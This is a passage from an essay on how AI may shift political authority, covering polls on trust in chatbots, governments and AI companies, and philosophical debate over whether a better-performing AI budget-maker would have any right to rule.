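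*The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield, 2026) compared the project's first seven samples with the world's population by country, gender and age. On average, about 66% of a sample would have had to come from different groups to match the population. No sample of 1,000 could match thousands of small groups exactly, but these samples achieved only about 43% of the best possible score.

Researchers can correct for this by giving more weight to people from under-represented groups, but their estimates then become less precise. Suppose half of a population is rural, but only 100 of 1,000 respondents are. Each rural answer has to count five times, so a few unusual people can shift the result. The standard formula divides the sample size by the sum, over all groups, of each group's squared share of the population divided by its share of the sample:

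1,000 / (0.5²/0.1 + 0.5²/0.9) = 360

The survey would be about as precise as a random sample of 360 people. Hadfield estimated that the project's real samples, of about 1,075 respondents, were only as precise as random samples of 189. That widens the margin of error on a figure near 50% from about three percentage points to seven. The 30-point gap between chatbots and officials is much too large to be sampling error, but a change from 37% to 38% could easily be.

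Weighting also cannot fix a sample whose members differ from other people of the same age, gender and country. Someone who earns money from online surveys probably uses chatbots more, and may like them more, than her neighbours do.

AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll of 1,036 randomly recruited American adults in July and August 2026, gave a very different impression of AI. Only 9% were extremely or very confident that information from AI was reliable, while 49% had little or no confidence in it. Confidence in AI was this low even though many Americans had lost trust in the government as a source. Since 2024, the share with a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal information had fallen from 26% to 16% for health care and from 22% to 13% for elections and politics.

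Survey results on trust in AI also depend on how the question is worded. Government Technology reported a survey from November 2025 in which 37% of Americans trusted AI searches to provide reliable information and 31% trusted information from the government. In the AP-NORC poll, about 42% were neither very confident in AI nor clearly doubtful. Many of them would probably say yes if asked only whether they trusted AI.

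### Replacing members of parliament

Surveys by IE University in Spain show how much wording can change support for replacing politicians with AI. In 2019, 25% of respondents in several European countries favoured letting AI make important decisions about running their country. In 2021, 51% of European respondents favoured reducing the number of members of parliament and giving those seats to an algorithm. In Spain, 66% did.

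The two questions differed too much to show that support for government by AI had doubled in two years. The second combined two proposals, and one of them, having fewer politicians, is popular in many countries whoever replaces them. It also kept some human members, while the first question did not mention any. A better survey would ask separately about cutting seats, giving the seats to experts, and giving them to AI.

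For example, German results differ widely between two surveys. In König's survey, only about one German in ten rated AI that replaced politicians as neutral or better. In IE University's 2021 survey, 54% of Germans opposed giving seats to an algorithm, so up to 46% did not.

Voters have had at least one chance to act on these opinions. In the United Kingdom's 2024 general election, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton as "AI Steve" and promised to follow policies that voters had developed with an AI system. He received 179 votes. This is weak evidence, because most independent candidates do badly, but it does not support the idea that half of Europeans want algorithms in parliament.

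### AI companies

An AI system can't own property, sign a contract or appear before a parliamentary committee, so its authority might pass to the company that runs it. But in the Collective Intelligence Project's index, only about 34% of people trusted AI companies, compared with 55% who trusted chatbots.

Part of this gap may come from the wording. The project asked whether chatbots act in people's best interests, but it asked whether companies do what is right. Someone can trust a chatbot to act in their interests and still doubt that the company that makes it does what is right.

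American polls are clearer. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 24% had some or a lot. *Governments Can Use AI to Repair Public Trust* (Gordon, 2026) cites a poll in which 27% trusted the federal government. The questions differed, but Americans who distrust the federal government do not seem to regard AI executives as a better alternative. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% also wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development.

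Opinion is more favorable in some other countries. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* found that trust was stable or rising in most countries outside the English-speaking world. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that confidence in industry to use AI in the public interest is higher in emerging economies than in rich ones.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether people would leave companies to regulate themselves. In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. People in all seven countries strongly supported regulating AI. They then chose between pairs of proposals that randomly varied in whether they prioritized safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms were in charge, and whether the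 rules were national or international.

Putting governments in charge instead of firms raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by only about three percentage points, while putting safety ahead of innovation raised it by 12. Respondents in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred governments, those in Brazil slightly preferred firms, and those in India and South Africa had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people are more open to private authority where the state is less able to govern complex technology.

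This counts against the idea that companies would gain the authority governments lost, but not decisively. People clearly wanted someone to control AI, and cared much less about who. On the other hand, trust in government made no difference to whether respondents wanted AI regulated. People who distrust their government apparently still want rules for AI, which gives the government a task they consider worthwhile.

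Companies could still gain power without gaining authority, because they can affect people's lives without anyone believing they have a right to decide. Suppose a vendor updates the benefits office's AI system and the new version is less likely to accept claims for back pain. Thousands of claimants would lose money because of the company's choice, but they would receive letters from the office and blame the minister. The Collective Intelligence Project warns of something similar with chatbots, whose makers can influence people who trust the product but distrust the company.

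### Governments, experts and political outsiders

A government that adopts AI early may keep or increase its authority. British respondents trusted the government more when they read only about the benefits of government AI use, although they also felt less in control. An early adopter would gain less authority over people in other countries. Voters might admire a neighbouring country's benefits office and demand a similar one, but they would not start to treat that country's laws as binding on them.

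Governments could also use AI to give people more influence. In the Collective Intelligence Project's ninth survey, 48.7% of participants said that one of the main things keeping them from having a say in community decisions was that their view would change nothing. 77.2% said they would be more likely to take part if an AI system sent them a personal report on how a decision would affect their household. People often overstate how likely they are to take part, and a report alone would not give their view any more weight. Gordon, who has helped American local governments consult residents for nearly two decades, says that officials hold meetings and collect opinions but rarely do much with them. AI could help officials analyse what people said, but if a council ignored the analysis, residents who suspected that their views change nothing would be more convinced of it.

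Human experts start from a stronger position than AI companies. In the Collective Intelligence Project's surveys, family doctors and public research institutions were the only groups that people trusted more than chatbots. Research institutions could become more important if the public relied on them to audit AI systems and check governments' claims about their own. But experts who claim the right to decide because they know best would have the same problem as the benefits staff. If AI outperformed them too, they would lose their main argument, much as Beetham's nobles did when people of low birth turned out to be capable.

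An anti-establishment politician could compare existing officials unfavourably with AI to argue that they are useless. Such a campaign might find support in the United States. WCBM's *Americans have little confidence in lawmakers managing AI policy* reports an NBC News poll of registered voters in which 33% had little confidence in either main party's ability to manage AI policy. But 57% thought AI's downsides outweighed its benefits, so an outsider might win more votes by attacking AI than by promising to govern with it.

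The Department of Government Efficiency, which President Trump set up in January 2025 and Elon Musk led in practice, came close to the pro-AI version. Its staff used AI to help choose which government contracts to cut. ProPublica reported that a tool they used at the Department of Veterans Affairs valued some contracts at $34 million when they were worth as little as $35,000. A politician can therefore use AI's reputation against civil servants whether or not the AI does better work. But no study has yet shown that outsiders gain votes when AI outperforms officials, and Trump created the department after he had won the election.

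The lost authority might also go to no one. People who lose faith in officials may become less willing to pay taxes, serve on juries or accept planning decisions, without becoming more willing to defer to a company, an expert or a machine.

### States and private owners of advanced AI

These polls concern AI that people already use, mostly as an adviser. Some researchers expect a much larger shift if AI systems can do almost any mental work. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) starts from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's argument that freedom survives only in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society are each strong enough to limit the other. A state that becomes too strong turns into a "despotic Leviathan" that people cannot restrain, while one that becomes too weak is an "absent Leviathan" that cannot protect them or enforce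 the law.

Bullock and colleagues think artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs as well as highly skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks, could push a country out of the corridor on either side. They say AI could replace the judgement of individual officials, automate whole agencies, and alter how voters' wishes reach the government. A state that controlled such AI could watch its citizens far more closely. If private actors acquired it first, people might see the state as feeble by comparison, and the state might find those actors hard to govern.

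Suppose a company sells private disability insurance and uses AI to pay valid claims within an hour, while the government benefits office takes four months. The company also sells a service that writes flawless appeals against the office's decisions, and the office cannot keep up with them. People who can afford the insurance start to wonder why their taxes should fund the office. If they vote to cut its budget, its service gets worse and more people leave.

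Governments' slowness makes this more plausible. Bullock and colleagues cite a trial in which AI helped a tax department look for fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that firms the AI had flagged did not exist, but the department acted slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for responding to such findings. A company with the same information would probably have stopped dealing with the firms that day.

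But people often buy a better private service without doubting the state's right to rule. Private couriers and clinics outperform public ones in many countries, and their customers still accept court rulings. AI companies also need the state to enforce their contracts, protect their property and approve their data centres, so governments have ways to control them. The polls suggest most people would want governments to use these powers. The account is most convincing for countries where the state already does little for people, which fits Brazilians' greater openness to private authority.

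The theory also allows for states becoming either much stronger or much weaker, so almost any outcome could seem to confirm it. It would be more useful if it specified when to expect each. For example, a state should lose authority where companies have better systems than its agencies and can sell them to anyone, and gain authority where the government can restrict access to the systems or take them over.

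### Losing influence without losing faith

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe a shift that would not require people to change their beliefs. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served human interests partly because they needed people to function. A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight in its army. Those people can strike, emigrate, rebel or do their jobs badly, so rulers have a reason to keep them reasonably content.

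If machines did most of this work, that reason would weaken. A government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies would lose little when workers went on strike, and one with automated police would not have to worry about officers refusing to fire on a crowd. Changes in one area would also speed up changes in others. Companies that grew rich from AI could pay for lobbying and media campaigns for rules that let them replace more people. This could happen without any AI system rebelling, and each step could look sensible at the time, such as replacing assessors who got 12% of claims wrong with a system that got 4% wrong.

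A government with enough AI could supervise people much more closely, and might then no longer need them to believe in its right to decide. Perceived legitimacy would then matter less. Elections could continue and polls could show high trust while voters had less and less power to make anyone act on the results.

One objection is that voters could prevent this while they still have influence, by taxing AI companies, giving every citizen a share of the profits, or requiring humans to hold certain posts. Kulveit and colleagues worry that such measures would put a country at a disadvantage, because one that kept humans in jobs machines did better could fall behind its rivals.

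Critics also point out that AI could help people protect themselves. If AI systems reliably did what their users wanted, millions of people could use them to understand new laws, spot threats to their influence and organise a response. But that might not be enough. Companies with obedient AI systems could still replace their staff with AI because their competitors were doing so, and together bring about a result that few of the companies' owners wanted.

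Countries that rely on oil revenue offer some evidence about governments that don't depend on taxing their people's work. Michael Ross (2001) found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy, which fits the theory. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed individual countries over long periods and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive when a government no longer needs its people's taxes. However, even Norway needs human teachers, soldiers and civil servants, and Kulveit and colleagues describe a world in which it would not.

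## Whether better performance gives a right to rule

Polls and experiments show who people believe should rule them, but people can be wrong about this. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt 2024) argues that writers on automated decisions often confuse legitimacy with public acceptance. An AI system might lack normative legitimacy even if every citizen believed it should govern.

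Suppose an AI system drafts a national budget to compete with parliament's. Economists trusted by every party forecast how much the average household in each income group would have each year after taxes and benefits.

| Income group | Parliament's budget | AI's budget |
|---|---|---|
| Poorest fifth | €14,000 | €14,600 |
| Second fifth | €23,000 | €23,700 |
| Middle fifth | €33,000 | €33,800 |
| Fourth fifth | €47,000 | €48,500 |
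| Richest fifth | €88,000 | €94,000 |

For ten years, the AI system has also forecast the economy more accurately than the finance ministry. Parliament debates the AI's budget for a week, rejects it by 180 votes to 120 and passes its own. Every income group will be poorer than it would have been under the AI's budget. It is unclear whether parliament had the right to reject it, and whether anyone would have the right to impose it anyway.

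### The argument from competence

The case for letting the AI system decide has three premises:

1. Some political decisions are better than others, whoever makes them.
2. Some person, group or system reliably makes the better decisions.
3. Whoever reliably makes the better decisions is entitled to decide.

Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* sets out a similar argument for epistocracy, or rule by people who know more. The philosopher David Estlund constructed that argument in order to attack it.

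Being entitled to decide can mean having permission to issue and enforce commands, or having the power to create duties, a distinction Enoch attributes to Estlund in *On Estlund's democratic authority*. A state with only the permission may fine people who don't pay its taxes, while a state with the power can make it wrong not to pay, even for someone who would never get caught.

Premise 1 is hard to deny completely. A budget that causes a famine is worse than one that does not, and members of parliament would have little reason to argue about budgets if none were better than any other. But the AI's budget is not better in every way. It gives the richest fifth €6,000 more and the poorest fifth only €600 more, which widens the gap between them. The averages could also hide losses. If nine in ten of the poorest households gained €800 and the rest lost €1,200, the average gain would still be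 €600. A member of parliament could vote against the budget for either reason without misunderstanding the forecast.

Innerarity (2023), in *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take over*, disputes premise 2. He accepts that AI could take over politics, but not that superior knowledge would be the reason. His view is plausible for choices that can't be scored, such as how much inequality to accept, but less so for forecasting tax revenue. A large part of any budget depends on forecasts.

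Premise 3 is the most controversial. It would matter even if the AI's designers fixed both of the budget's faults and parliament still rejected the budget.

### Authority as a service

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz gave an influential account of how better performance can justify authority. He argued that a party normally has authority over a person if she would act better on the reasons she already has by following its directives than by relying on her own judgement.

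Suppose a benefits officer who wants to apply the law correctly gets 88% of claims right on her own and would get 96% right by following an AI system. If she followed it only when she agreed with it, she would still be acting on her own judgement and would get 88% right. To benefit, she has to let its decision replace hers. Raz calls a reason that works this way pre-emptive.

Raz later added that this applies only where deciding well matters more than deciding for oneself. A system that chose better spouses than people choose for themselves would still have no right to arrange their marriages. By contrast, when an officer assesses a disability claim, it hardly matters whether she reaches the right answer by her own judgement. A budget is a harder case, because a country may care about running its own affairs even if it runs them somewhat worse.

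Raz also thought that political authority depends on the power to get people to act together. If one citizen paid the taxes in the AI's budget while everyone else paid parliament's, she would lose money and nobody would get the promised benefits. So even on Raz's account, citizens would have no duty to follow the AI's budget after parliament rejected it. His account does suggest, though, that members of parliament had good reason to pass the AI's budget.

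Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers Raz's approach the most promising route to legitimacy for AI, because people would need to judge only the system's record, not its reasoning. But Rost thinks judging the record becomes harder as the system's advantage grows. A vastly superior AI could change the economy so much that nobody could tell what would have happened under a different budget. It could also influence the statistics people used to judge it. People could look for better statistics, but perhaps only the AI could tell whether those measured what people cared about.

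This is a serious problem for an AI system far beyond human ability, but not for the one in the benefits office, whose work auditors can still check. The budget system is in between, because people can compare its forecasts with what happened but can't observe how the economy would have done under the budget that parliament rejected.

Another objection is that advice, however reliable, does not give the adviser authority over what people do. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, by the legal philosopher Scott Hershovitz, distinguishes authorities on what to believe from authorities on what to do, and gives the Pope as an example of both for Catholics. The AI system's forecasts could make it an authority on what to believe without making it an authority on what to do.

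*Political authority and expertise* quotes Stephen Darwall's slogan for the objection: "No preemptive reasons without the standing to hold accountable." You may be foolish to ignore your accountant's advice, but he can't demand an apology. Members of parliament who ignore a better budget may likewise be making a mistake without defying anyone they had a duty to obey. If they have wronged the voters, it is the voters who can hold them to account.

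### What governments owe their citizens

Jason Brennan's defence of epistocracy starts from the rights of people who have to live with political decisions. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), he argued that the state should not enforce a jury's verdict if the jury ignored the evidence or convicted someone out of spite, and that citizens have a similar right not to live under important decisions that voters made incompetently or in bad faith. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he suggested experimenting with epistocracy, for example by giving informed people more votes or letting a body of experts veto laws.

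Brennan does not need premise 3. He argues that incompetent people have no right to rule others, which doesn't imply that the most competent people do. A defendant convicted by a careful jury can't complain that a more competent jury was available. Similarly, if members of parliament studied the AI's budget and rejected it because it increased inequality, they seem to have decided competently. But if they rejected it without reading it because a rival party liked it, Brennan would have a reason to deny that they had the right to impose the result.

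Better AI could raise the standard of competence, though. A doctor is not careless for failing to use a test that does not exist, but might be careless for failing to use one that every hospital has. A parliament that refused to look at the most accurate forecasts available might also fall below the standard. Brennan's principle could therefore require parliament to consult the AI system, but not to obey it.

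### A technocracy of AI

Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, argues directly for giving AI political power. He imagines a society with a "magical decision box", which takes in goals and constraints and produces policies. Tests show that it does much better than human experts and has made no major errors, but nobody can work out how it reasons. In Sætra's view, politics should first establish a society's basic values, and the society should then adopt whatever policies serve them best. He argues that AI should have the power to find and enact those policies in the areas where it does so better than people.

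Sætra considers several objections, including that people need politics to live well and that they will not accept a government they take no part in. He replies that most citizens have little part in making policy now, and that a debate about basic values might be easier to join than one about technical details. Another objection is that machines should not make decisions that affect human wellbeing. Sætra points out that this would rule out driver-assistance systems in cars. He suggests making someone accountable by having a human council oversee the AI or by holding its makers legally responsible.

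His defence holds only if people keep democratic control of society's goals and can monitor the AI, intervene and fall back on something else if it fails. He mentions that the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted many machine-learning models because they had learned from normal behaviour.

The budget shows why the first condition is hard to meet. Suppose parliament had told the AI system to raise every group's income without mentioning the gap between rich and poor. The system's budget would have done what parliament asked, but some members might have realised how much they cared about the gap only when they saw the table. People often discover what they value by looking at the options, so parliament would need the power to send the budget back, which would make the AI system closer to an adviser than a ruler.

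In the Pondering AI interview *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, Sætra said that democracies always contain some technocracy but should be wary of going "all out".

### Expertise and authority

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund accepts that some people make better political decisions than others but denies that this entitles them to rule. He calls the assumption that it does the "expert/boss fallacy". For example, a passenger who drives better than you has no right to take the wheel of your car. A supporter of epistocracy could answer that the car is yours, whereas a country belongs to everyone in it, and bad decisions by some citizens harm the rest. But if a country belongs to everyone, the most competent citizens need a reason for ruling that the others could accept.

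Estlund therefore proposes that nobody has authority over others unless its justification is acceptable to all qualified points of view. A qualified point of view is roughly a reasonable one, so a tax cheat could not escape the law just by objecting to it. Estlund argues that rule by the educated fails this test because a reasonable person could suspect that educated people share biases that nobody has yet identified.

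An AI system does not belong to a social class, but reasonable people could have similar suspicions about its training data or the company that built it. The system would fail the test if even one qualified point of view rejected its rule, so the 120 votes for its budget do not show that it passes.

Reasonable people object to parliaments too, so one could argue that the test shouldn't apply only to AI. Estlund answers that majority rule needs less justification because it doesn't place some citizens permanently under the rule of others. Each person has one vote, and those who lose this year may win next year. This answer is less convincing if a permanent minority is in much the same position as the subjects of an epistocracy.

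Estlund's view leaves open the possibility of government by AI in the future. He thinks democracy's authority depends partly on its tendency to decide better than chance, since otherwise a coin toss would be just as fair and much cheaper. Performance therefore counts, but only among arrangements that are acceptable to every reasonable point of view. If rule by an AI system came to meet that condition, its better decisions would be a strong argument for it.

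In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) discuss whether experts or the public should decide what values AI systems follow. They think that critics of expert control would do better to object to illegitimate coercion than to illegitimate authority. The critics would have to show, among other things, that an AI system's values can coerce its users. Coercion is easier to show for a government budget than for a chatbot, because the state punishes people who don't pay their taxes.

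### Being treated as an equal

Some philosophers object to rule by the competent mainly because it treats other people as inferiors. Thomas Christiano argued in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that a just society must advance everyone's interests equally, and that people must be able to see that it does. People disagree about justice, make mistakes, and tend to confuse others' interests with their own. An equal vote lets each of them see that their interests and judgement count as much as anyone else's.

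The table would give citizens some evidence that the AI's budget served their interests, but not that their judgement counted. If the AI system could overrule parliament, a citizen who cared more about inequality than about her own income could not change the result by voting. Christiano also limits parliaments' authority. A majority that took away a minority's right to vote would deny the equality on which its own authority depends.

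Christiano's theory is more favourable to AI in the benefits office. He thinks agencies and courts have authority mainly because they carry out the elected assembly's decisions and protect citizens' equality. An AI system that applied a statute more accurately would seem to carry out those decisions better.

In *Rule Over None* (2014), Niko Kolodny argued that democracy is valuable because it prevents some people from being the social superiors of others. Citizens have equal opportunities to influence political decisions, so none of them rules over the others. On this account, a kind and competent king would be objectionable even if everyone were richer under him.

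A machine may be different from a king, because Kolodny is concerned with inequality between people. If a company set the AI system's goals, its executives would have a power over the budget that other citizens lacked, and Kolodny's objection would apply. If nobody controlled the system, all citizens would be equally powerless over it, and the objection might not apply. Sætra similarly says that no particular group would have reason to object to rule by the magical decision box if people had not made the box.

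But equal powerlessness is an unattractive kind of equality. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as not being subject to anyone's uncontrolled power, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. Rost argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI system would dominate people who had no effective way to challenge it. This is a stronger objection than Kolodny's to rule by a machine that nobody controls, provided the machine is an agent with a will of its own rather than a force of nature.

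### Whether groups know best

Hélène Landemore challenges premise 2 by arguing that the many decide better than the few. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), she relies on research suggesting that a varied group can solve a problem better than a group of the best individual problem-solvers, because its members get stuck in different places. For example, a member of parliament from a farming district might notice a flaw in a fuel tax that economists had missed.

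She also used mathematical results about majority voting, including one that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose each voter has a 60% chance of choosing the better of two budgets, independently of the others. A majority of three voters will be right 64.8% of the time:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

With 101 voters, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, so it would beat an AI system that is right 95% of the time, even though the system is much better than any one voter.

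But real voters are not independent. If all 101 copied the same newspaper, the majority would be right only as often as the newspaper. A majority can also be less accurate than its members. If each of 101 independent voters had a 45% chance of being right, the majority would be right only about 16% of the time. Citizens who all asked the same AI system how to vote would gain its accuracy but lose the independence that can make a group more accurate than its members.

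Landemore compared inclusive groups with smaller groups of people. Her claim could still be true if AI decided better than either, but it would no longer be a reason for people to keep the final decision. Rost points out that her argument assumes people who think in broadly similar ways, and leaves open what happens when one decision-maker has a very different kind of mind.

A defender of her view could reply that people and AI together might do better than AI alone. Danaher used chess to show the limits of this reply. When he wrote, human-computer teams played the best chess, but strong human players could make poor partners because they second-guessed the computer too often. Chess programs have since become so good that a human partner adds little. In politics, people would still contribute information about their own lives and wishes, but the AI could collect this by asking them. If better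 decisions were all that mattered, people would have a strong claim to be consulted but a weak claim to decide.

### Decisions that people cannot follow

Even if a parliament wanted to let AI decide, citizens might not be able to understand the decisions. Danaher uses the term algocracy for a system in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions. He argues that legitimate procedures must let people take part in decisions and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder.

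Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item wherever there is space. This saves space and time, but workers can't find anything without the software's directions. They know why the system exists but can't follow what it does. He thinks this kind of general explanation is not enough when the state coerces people, and that they must be able to examine the factors behind its decisions.

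Letting humans review the decisions would not necessarily help. If the system is too complex for anyone to interpret, reviewers will have nothing to review. If only specialists can interpret it, everyone else will have to trust them, which is a form of epistocracy.

Danaher sees a trade-off between the benefits of using algorithms in government and people's ability to understand and take part in its decisions. Algorithms can find tax evaders that officials would miss, and might be fairer if their designers managed to keep human prejudices out of them. He does not conclude that governments should reject algorithms.

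The usual reply is that human government is opaque too. Few citizens could explain how a finance ministry chose its tax rates, and ministers don't always give their real reasons. Sætra thinks it may be enough for experts to show what a policy will achieve. Danaher answers that dependence on human experts is a compromise to improve on if possible, not a standard to aim for.

Rost distinguishes systems that are opaque only because their owners keep them secret from systems whose reasoning is beyond human minds. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), which involved the first kind, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a commercial risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, although the company treated its method as a trade secret. The court required warnings about the score's limitations and barred judges from letting it determine the sentence. A law could have forced the company to disclose the method,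 but no law could make the second kind of system comprehensible.

Some political theorists have extended Christiano's idea of publicity to the machine-learning systems that officials use. They argue that a public decision needs reasons that connect the law to the facts of the case, and that people must have access to those reasons. If police fined a woman for speeding because she drives a sports car and sports car drivers often speed, they would be using a real statistical pattern, but it would not show that she had been speeding. Similarly, a machine-learning system may refuse a disability claim because the claimant resembles people whose claims failed.

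This objection is weaker when applied to the budget. Parliaments make rules for whole groups, so they can reasonably rely on patterns among groups. The AI system's forecasts would be an ordinary reason for changing a tax rate, but a poor reason for finding that a particular person had evaded tax.

The same theorists allow opaque systems if the institutions around them are open and give reasons, including reasons for using such a system, and if people can appeal to a body that doesn't rely on machine learning. The benefits office could probably meet these conditions.

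### Explanations to the public

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) argues that the powerful owe explanations mainly to the political community, not just to the people their decisions affect. He asks whether power serves good ends, whether the powerful use it in the right way, and whether they have the right to use it. The AI's budget might serve good ends, but the system would have no right to set taxes because nobody authorised it to do so.

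Lazar argues that authorisation has to be public. He imagines a town that secretly selects 100 people at random to enforce its litter laws and keeps no record of their names. When one of them orders you to pick something up, you can't tell whether she is an enforcer or just a stranger giving orders. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her authority. Some philosophers disagree, and think that a government could be legitimate even if ordinary people were in no position to know it.

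One objection to Lazar is that results matter more than explanations. Most patients would prefer an unexplained treatment to a well-understood one that works less well. He answers that researchers can test treatments in trials, and that patients usually have good reason to trust their doctors, who want them to recover. Governments' use of AI often lacks these safeguards. The benefits office has at least one of them, because auditors can check its decisions. It therefore has a better excuse for using a system it does not fully understand than a government would have for adopting an unexplained budget.

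Lazar also has a good answer to the point that human minds are opaque. An institution can explain a decision without knowing what went on in anyone's head, by showing which rules it applied, what evidence it used, whether it treated like cases alike and who had the power to decide. He thinks governments could already give such explanations for many AI systems. The opacity of AI is therefore more a reason to build and use it differently than never to use it.

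Citizens who followed a system they could not understand would still lack something. Lazar compares them to a person who bases every decision on a horoscope and happens to do well. She gets what she wants, but is less in charge of her life than someone who makes the same choices and knows why they are right. *Public conception of political authority* similarly distinguishes an authority that acts "in our name" from one that acts "for us". The AI would set the budget for the citizens, but not in their name.

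### Predicting how people would vote

An AI system could try to make its budget the citizens' own by working out what they want. Brennan discussed an early version, in which statisticians use data on voters' knowledge and preferences to estimate what a better-informed public would choose. Suppose the AI system's makers reported that 64% of citizens would support its budget if they understood it, and that similar predictions had nearly always been right.

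Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that such a model could guide a political community but should not make binding decisions for it. In their view, no collective will exists independently of the procedures for finding it. Polls, elections and AI models give approximations that depend on how their designers framed the questions and combined the answers.

A simple example shows the difficulty. Three equally large groups of voters rank three ways to spend a surplus:

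| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Hospitals | Tax cuts | Police |
| Group 2 | Tax cuts | Police | Hospitals |
| Group 3 | Police | Hospitals | Tax cuts |

Two-thirds of voters could prefer hospitals to tax cuts, two-thirds tax cuts to police, and two-thirds police to hospitals. Whichever the government chose, a majority would prefer another option. An AI system that knew every voter's ranking would still need a rule for choosing a winner, and different rules could give different results. Someone has to choose the rule, and the rankings don't determine who should.

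Preferences don't always go in circles like this. With only two budgets, a clear majority may well prefer one, and the AI system might correctly predict which. But predicting that someone would agree doesn't mean she has agreed. A bank that knows you would accept a loan can't start charging you interest before you sign. People may also change their minds during a campaign, and a vote lets them remove the people who made the decision.

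Supporters of AI can fairly reply that elections are crude. A voter chooses a party once every few years and may dislike half of its policies, so an AI model could represent her views on the budget much better than her member of parliament does. That is a good reason for parliament to take the 64% seriously or hold a referendum. If the prediction was right, the referendum would pass the budget and give it the authority that the prediction lacked.

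### When a government performs too badly

Parliament has a fairly strong case for a right to reject the AI's budget, but that case does not give it a right to govern however badly it likes. Harvard Magazine's *Leadership without good judgment undermines government legitimacy* describes the political theorist Arthur Applbaum's view that the right to rule depends on how governments use power as well as on how they gain it. If parliament's budget left a region without food while there was plenty elsewhere, it would be hard to say that the region's people had a duty to accept it.

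Even then, the right to rule would not pass automatically to the best performer. Parents may keep their children even if other people in town would raise them better. If they neglect the children badly enough, they can lose custody, but a court then has to decide who gets it, and it looks for someone suitable, not necessarily the best parent in town.

Buchanan (2002) argued in *Political Legitimacy and Democracy* that where democratic authorisation is possible, only a democratic government can be legitimate. If he is right, a country whose parliament had failed this badly should hold a new election if it could. Voters could then choose a party that promised to adopt the AI's budget. If an election was impossible, for example during a war, the case for letting the AI system manage food supplies temporarily would be better, provided that people could take the power back once they could vote.
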